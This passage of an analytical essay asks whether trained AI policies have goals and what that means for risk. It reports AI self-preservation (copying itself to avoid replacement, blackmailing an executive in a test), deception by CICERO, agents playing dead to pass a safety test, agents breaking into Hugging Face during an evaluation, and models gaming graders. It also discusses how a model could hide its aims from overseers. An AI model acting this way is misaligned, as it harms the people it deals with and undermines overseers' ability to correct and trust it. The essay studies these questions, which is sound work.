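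In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it. He concluded that the chatbot didn't want to be shut down. Gefter found that the prompt in a test of this kind included instructions to promote renewable energy and to achieve this goal "at all cost", along with a statement that nothing else mattered. Some models have also resisted being shut down in other tests, which again raises the question of where the behaviour came from.

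Gefter's criticism is a good reason not to infer a will to survive from such a case, but the behaviour may still have had a goal, because an instruction can give a model one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes Hinton's view that any sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt survival as a subgoal. She told Gefter that people don't work this way, since someone fetching a coffee doesn't first gather resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. Mitchell is right that a goal doesn't automatically lead to extreme measures, but telling a model that nothing else matters removes many of the ordinary reasons for restraint.

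### Instruction, imitation or training?

A model that acts to preserve itself might be following its prompt, which may include an instruction to do so or a task that survival helps it complete. It might be imitating human text, in which people and fictional robots usually try to stay alive. Or training might have strengthened self-preservation because models that kept going earned more reward. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the experiment.

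| Change to the experiment | If instruction explains it | If imitation explains it | If training strengthened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the goal out of the prompt | The behaviour stops | It continues if the scene still reads like a survival story | It continues |
| Describe the same choices as dull bookkeeping | It continues while the goal remains | It fades | It continues if the situation still resembles training |
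| Train two copies of a model, and penalize only one for running out of energy | Both copies act alike | Both copies act alike | Only the penalized copy guards its energy |

GPT-4o's response to the sentence about a game fits imitation best, because the sentence changed the story but not the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged attack rate fits imitation less well, although a player in a game may also want to win. The renewable-energy test fits instruction, but confirming this would require rerunning it without the demand to succeed at all costs.

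Researchers could test Hinton's explanation by giving an agent in the simulated world a task it can finish only by using up its last energy. If it values survival only as a means to other goals, it should finish the task and die. An agent that refused, even when the story changed and the prompt made the task's importance clear, would be pursuing survival for some other reason.

The two copies in the last row of the table would do the same tasks and differ only in whether running out of energy reduces their reward. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning instead wouldn't be enough, because that training also makes models better at following instructions and at long tasks, and those improvements alone might increase self-preservation.

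The researchers would then have to test both copies in a world where saving energy no longer helps. If the penalized copy kept saving energy there, like the agent that kept collecting useless keys, training would have turned saving energy from a means into a goal in itself, even though the model has no body that needs energy.

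## What follows for the risk from trained policies?

A trained policy can do a lot of harm without having goals, but goals make some kinds of harm more likely and much harder to prevent.

### Harm without goals

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, misled its human opponents even though Meta had tried to train it to be honest. In Diplomacy, players make and break alliances as they compete for territory. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise, so it can't have made the promise in good faith and changed its plans later.

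Park and colleagues define deception so that even someone who doubts that machines have goals needn't settle whether CICERO really meant to deceive anybody. In their sense, a system deceives people if it systematically gives them false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. In an appendix, they argue that this definition works on very different views of what such systems are. Some philosophers think that having a goal just means behaving in a suitably complex way, and they can say that CICERO had the goal of winning. Others require special internal representations, which researchers may or may not find. If a language model only plays roles, it can still learn to play deceptive ones, sometimes when nobody expects it. Even if it merely predicts the next word, some of its predictions leave people with true beliefs and others with false ones.

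Boudry uses a stricter definition from biology, where a deceiver must gain something at its victim's expense. A moth with misleading wing markings does not know what it is doing, but its genes spread when the markings fool a predator. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable, so in his view it only appears to deceive. CICERO's promise may not have been a deception by this definition, but it still left England badly defended.

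Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that chatbots want to survive, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry agrees in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, where he discusses a test in which the chatbot Claude managed email for an invented company. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it, found evidence that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Boudry blames the set-up, in which nearly every detail pointed towards blackmail and worried colleagues wrote about the replacement as if a friend were about to die. Whatever the explanation, a real executive would have received the same threat. Boudry still concludes that today's agents shouldn't have unrestricted access to anyone's email or money.

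We have less reason to expect a system without a goal to persist and find new methods when something blocks it. Suppose a bank's checks stop 95 percent of fraudulent transfers. A system that follows a script and tries once gets through 5 percent of the time. A system that tries 20 different methods, each with an independent 5 percent chance, gets through at least once about 64 percent of the time. The bank can stop the script by blocking its one method, but a system that pursues the money may try methods the bank has never seen.

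Role-play can also include persistence, since a model playing a determined thief may keep trying as thieves in stories do. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* traces such humanlike behaviour partly to the early phase of training, when a model has to predict realistic dialogue and stories. If the thief's persistence comes only from the story, changing the story may end it, as happened with most of GPT-4o's attacks in the simulated world. But if training has strengthened the pursuit of money across many kinds of tasks, changing the story is less likely to stop it.

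### Staying switched on as a means to an end

Hinton argues that an intelligent machine would adopt survival as a subgoal, which is compatible with almost all of the argument from needs. In his argument, the machine needs nothing for itself and gets its goals from people, but it arrives at the goal of surviving by reasoning about its task. Di Paolo's robot, which would put its own existence before any job, is therefore not a counterexample.

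Mitchell correctly replies that nobody who fetches a coffee first makes sure that no one can stop them, but the reason may have little to do with being human. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent, and a precaution that rules out interruption takes time and effort worth 0.05. The precaution isn't worth taking if the chance of interruption is 1 percent, because it gains only 0.01 on average, but it is worth taking if the chance is 30 percent, because it then gains 0.3. A trip to fetch coffee is short and seldom interrupted, and preventing all interference would take a person far more effort than the coffee is worth. An agent on a long task may face more interruptions, and if it can copy its files to another computer, the precaution may take almost no effort.

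Mitchell also points out that nobody expects Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to secure its power supply before making a video. Boudry notes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. He thinks this is because its goal is confined to the game. But a chess engine can only output chess moves, none of which could prevent the shutdown. An agent that can run commands on a computer has many more options, so the lack of resistance from chess engines is weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

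Mitchell, following the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, thinks that people who imagine a machine pursuing one goal whatever the consequences are really describing a large corporation. This may well explain where the fear came from, but it doesn't make the fear unreasonable. A corporation has no hunger or pain, yet it can pursue profit for decades and fight attempts to close it down. Its staff have bodily needs, but it may keep pursuing profit even if many of them would prefer it didn't.

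In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) reaches a conclusion like Hinton's without attributing to machines any ends of their own. Following Aristotle, he holds that an oak grows and reproduces by nature, whereas a bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. But once someone wants a bed, it has to be stable, roughly flat and the right size, although nothing in the nature of wood requires this. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that some things have to be in place if a given end is to come about. Fourie argues that gathering resources and staying in operation can become necessary in this way for an AI system with a long task.

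If Fourie is right, engineers can't remove these tendencies the way they would fix a software bug. He recommends managing them by limiting what a system can do and perhaps how far ahead it plans. His argument also counts directly against premise 4 of the argument from needs, because he accepts that all of a machine's ends come from outside but still expects some of the dangerous conduct.

A step can be hypothetically necessary, meaning that success requires it, without the machine taking it, just as a builder who runs out of bricks may leave the house unfinished. A system that plans could work out that it has to keep running to finish its task, and one that doesn't plan could pick up the tendency to keep running in training if attempts that kept going scored better. Even then, the task may not depend on one copy. If another copy can read the notes and finish repairing a program, an agent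 that cares only about the repair has no reason to protect itself, but it does have a reason to prevent its replacement by a model that would abandon the repair.

Boudry thinks developers can avoid the problem by giving a machine goals that apply only while it is running and always allow new instructions. He also suggests cutting its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. If a machine gets a reward of 1 for finishing its task, and people switch it off early 30 percent of the time, it averages 0.7 by never resisting. If it always resists, and finishes unless someone catches it, it averages 0.5 when the chance of detection is 50 percent and 0.9 when the chance is 10 percent. The rule discourages resistance here only if developers catch it more than 30 percent of the time. Otherwise it rewards resistance that they don't notice, much as Google's misplaced penalty favoured shortcuts that the model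 didn't mention.

### What training strengthens

Training might also give a policy a dangerous aim directly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports the warning and the worry behind it, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people and that models are learning to game the grading. Both could happen even if the models have no needs.

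Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza, for example, would rather collect the reward and leave the pizza. Turner argues on his website, TurnTrout, that networks trained by reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. In his view, reward shapes a network's habits of thought roughly as a chisel shapes wood.

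*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure by which a learning process judges success from the state that an agent acts to bring about. The two can differ once training ends, because the agent keeps acting but its score no longer changes its weights. In CoinRun, training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the agent headed for the end of the level.

Many language models have since learned to cheat on their tasks, and people have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong. Writing as TurnTrout, he answers that the models almost always find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results straight into a program, rather than searching for ways to maximize reward. This difference is real but only mildly reassuring, because Turner's 2022 definition didn't require an agent to represent reward or search for it. A model that reliably preferred a fake solution that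 passed over a real one that failed would therefore meet that definition.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a more general principle in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They expect AI systems to have internal patterns, including motives, that produce behaviour which gets those same patterns selected. The selected-effects account uses a similar loop to explain what a part is for, whereas Mallen and Shlegeris use it to predict what a model will be like. Several very different motives fit this principle. A model might aim at reward, have different habits for different situations, or have almost any long-term goal and perform well in training because that helps it gain influence later.

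Suppose a model is trained to repair programs, and in 2 of every 100 training tasks the tests are faulty and reject a correct repair. A model that aims to do what the user wants scores 98 out of 100, while one that aims to pass the tests scores 100. A model that wants influence after training also scores 100 if it realizes that high scores are the way to get it. Training then favours both of these motives over the aim of doing what the user wants, but favours neither over the other because their scores are equal.

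Even a slight advantage can have a large effect over many rounds of training. If a better-scoring pattern starts out controlling 1 decision in 1,000, and each round multiplies its odds of controlling a decision by 1.02, it will control about half of all decisions after 350 rounds.

Developers who looked only at the scores couldn't distinguish between the two motives that earn 100, but those motives would have different effects later. A model that cares only about its test results has little reason to resist shutdown once it has been graded. A model that wants lasting influence has a reason to resist whenever it could succeed, and to appear cooperative until then.

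Training on many kinds of tasks may favour an interest in the score itself. Suppose a model practises 100 kinds of tasks, 10 times each. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced at most 10 times, but a habit of working out how graders will judge the result could be reinforced up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* formalizes this advantage, which depends on whether learning carries over from one kind of task to another. Thinking explicitly about reward could also help a model discover better ways of getting it, so the motive might spread even if it was ineffective at first.

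The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, may be an example. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than stealing the answers. We would expect this if training had strengthened an interest in grading, but it isn't proof, because the agents might have been curious about the scoring for a reason specific to that test. The harm was real in either case, and nothing in the finding suggests that the agents were trying to stay alive.

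Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls the pursuit of reward and similar aims "fitness-seeking." Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that these aims are plausible because they are simple and lead to high scores without unnecessary reasoning about means. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the main near-term danger is that such systems try to do well only where someone can check. A model might write excellent code but careless safety research, because tests catch bad code more easily than bad arguments. Its aims might also change after release as copies share information and begin to coordinate, so a model that was safe at launch could become less safe.

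The behavioural selection model also ignores some of the more concrete ways motives can arise, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges. One reader of the original post objected that it omits reflection, which could lead a capable AI system to revise its motives in ways that training never selected. The model is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous possibilities than for showing which is most likely.

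### Domesticated or feral?

The selection described so far takes place inside a single network. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will also act on whole AI systems. There are many systems, some do better than others, and companies keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He expects competition to push companies and governments towards the most effective agents, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. If he is right, AI will soon go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun can't rely on the fact that it hasn't done so yet.

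Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. When humans decide which animals breed, they can select against aggression, and AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release. Engineers also choose many of the changes deliberately and copy ideas from their rivals, which makes AI development less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred vicious dogs and could build lethal weapons, but they see no compelling reason to expect selfish machines by default.

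Competition alone doesn't determine the risk, because it has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and regulators enforce common standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft. They reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA either, although their crops, such as potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous. So breeding without understanding needn't produce selfishness, but it can produce something dangerous that the breeder didn't want.

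One argument is that a clever system might hide its selfish aims from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection is a good one against a purely evolutionary account, but a system could have a reason to hide something without starting out selfish. If it had learned to pursue good test results instead of working programs, it could hide this just to stop developers from changing its aim, and survival would again be only a means. Boudry and Friederich leave arguments about such means outside the scope of their paper.

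In one case that Park and colleagues describe, selection produced concealment without any such reasoning. Researchers used a safety test to eliminate digital agents that copied themselves too fast, and the agents evolved to play dead during the test. The test was meant to select for slow copying, but it selected for agents that seemed slow while being tested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) fear the same result from AI breeding. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

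Boudry's main reply is that a deployed language model has no stake in the outcome. Some of his readers objected that the lack of a stake matters less and less. One pointed out that agents already pursue goals over short periods, and expected these periods to lengthen quickly. Another argued that a system can act against people without malice or consciousness, as long as something rewards open-ended optimization. These objections show why a model may be dangerous without a stake in anything, though they don't show that it has one.

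All sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and accept that blind selection over many generations could produce machines that fight for dominance and resist being switched off. Müller and colleagues think this is closer than Boudry does. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. Copying is only one of the things evolution requires.

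Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to remove feral systems could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose a million copies are loose, and 1,000 of them happen to be good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 10 percent of the good hiders. That leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 900 good hiders, so the share of good hiders rises from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. A second clean-up with the same removal rates raises it to about 89 percent.

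Boudry doesn't expect such a contest to end in human extinction. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but expects domesticated AI to help people fight the feral kind. That defence works only if the domesticated systems are on our side, and we may not be able to tell from their behaviour whether they are.

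Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* proposes controlling which systems can replicate and changing the selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a way to measure when a system is evolvable enough to justify such controls. This measure would cover the whole setup in which a model runs, because a model that can't copy itself in a chat window may be able to do so with access to servers.

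### Can charm keep a model in service?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that they missed the old model, often because of its warmth, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. This shows that a model already in use can affect its own future, because something about GPT-4o's behaviour led users to protest, and their protests led to its return. That is consistent with Boudry, who denies that a deployed model's future depends on how well it deceives people but accepts that consumers favour helpful and cooperative models.

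It is less certain that warmth was the reason. Some people had probably built their work around the model's behavior or disliked the new model. But if warmth was the reason, it lasted partly because it made people want to keep the model. On Garson's theory, warmth might then have acquired the function of making users attached, since models compete for the same users and computers. The protests also gave OpenAI a reason to deliberately copy the trait into later models.

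Müller and colleagues have since warned of selection like this. In a passage Boudry quotes, they suggest that even if companies select for docility, platforms and users may select for engagement. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders instead of one. He thinks saying that such a model manipulates its users makes no more sense than saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs. The harm comes from human aims, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

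Domestication is a reasonable description of GPT-4o's return, which certainly wasn't blind evolution. But the company had decided to withdraw the model and its users got that decision changed, so the company didn't fully control the selection. If this happened repeatedly, domestication could still leave companies with models that are hard to withdraw, even if nobody meant to breed them for that and no model ever resisted shutdown.

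None of this shows that GPT-4o had the goal of staying in service. Its weights didn't change because of the protests, so it couldn't have learned from them that warmth would bring it back. To test for such a goal in a later model, researchers could put it in situations where warmth would lead people to withdraw it and coldness would lead them to keep it. If the model stayed warm, it would be showing a trait that had once helped keep a model in service. If it turned cold whenever coldness would keep it running, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to stay.

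### What each account leads us to expect

Whether a trained policy has functions or goals depends on which account we use, but the answer helps us assess risk only if it changes what we should expect the policy to do. Accounts based on history lead us to look at what training rewarded, and the organizational account leads us to look at how people run the system now. A policy that has no goals on a given account may still resist shutdown because of its prompt, its role or a habit.

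| Account | Does a trained policy qualify? | Shutdown | New situations | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's account of functions | Yes, its parts contribute to what it can do | No expectation until researchers study the parts involved | A part's contribution may change | Identical copies doing the same work have the same functions |
| Selected-effects account | Its parts do, if training counts as selection | Resistance is likelier if training strengthened it or something that leads to it | Old tendencies may continue where they no longer help | Copies can inherit functions, and traits that get a model copied can spread |
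| Organizational account | Only its role in a self-maintaining system gives it or its parts functions | Whatever keeps that system running can have a function, including blocking the off switch | Functions change when the system's upkeep changes | Identical copies can differ in function if people run them differently |
| Butlin's account of goals | Yes, if it learned from the results of its actions over whole episodes | Resistance is likelier if staying on helped it to score well, or if it can work out that it would help | It may find new means to what training rewarded, which may not be what people intended | Copies of the weights share what it learned, but a network that only imitates its moves has no goals |
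| Interpretationism | Yes, if attributing goals predicts its behaviour well | It will resist if that makes sense given its goals and beliefs | It will change its methods while its goal stays the same | Copies that behave alike have the same goals, but different prompts can give them different ones |
| Enactivism | Not as people usually run it, though perhaps if it had to maintain itself | It won't resist for its own sake, but may do so because of a prompt or a role | It has no concerns of its own to guide it | Easy copying suggests that it has nothing at stake |
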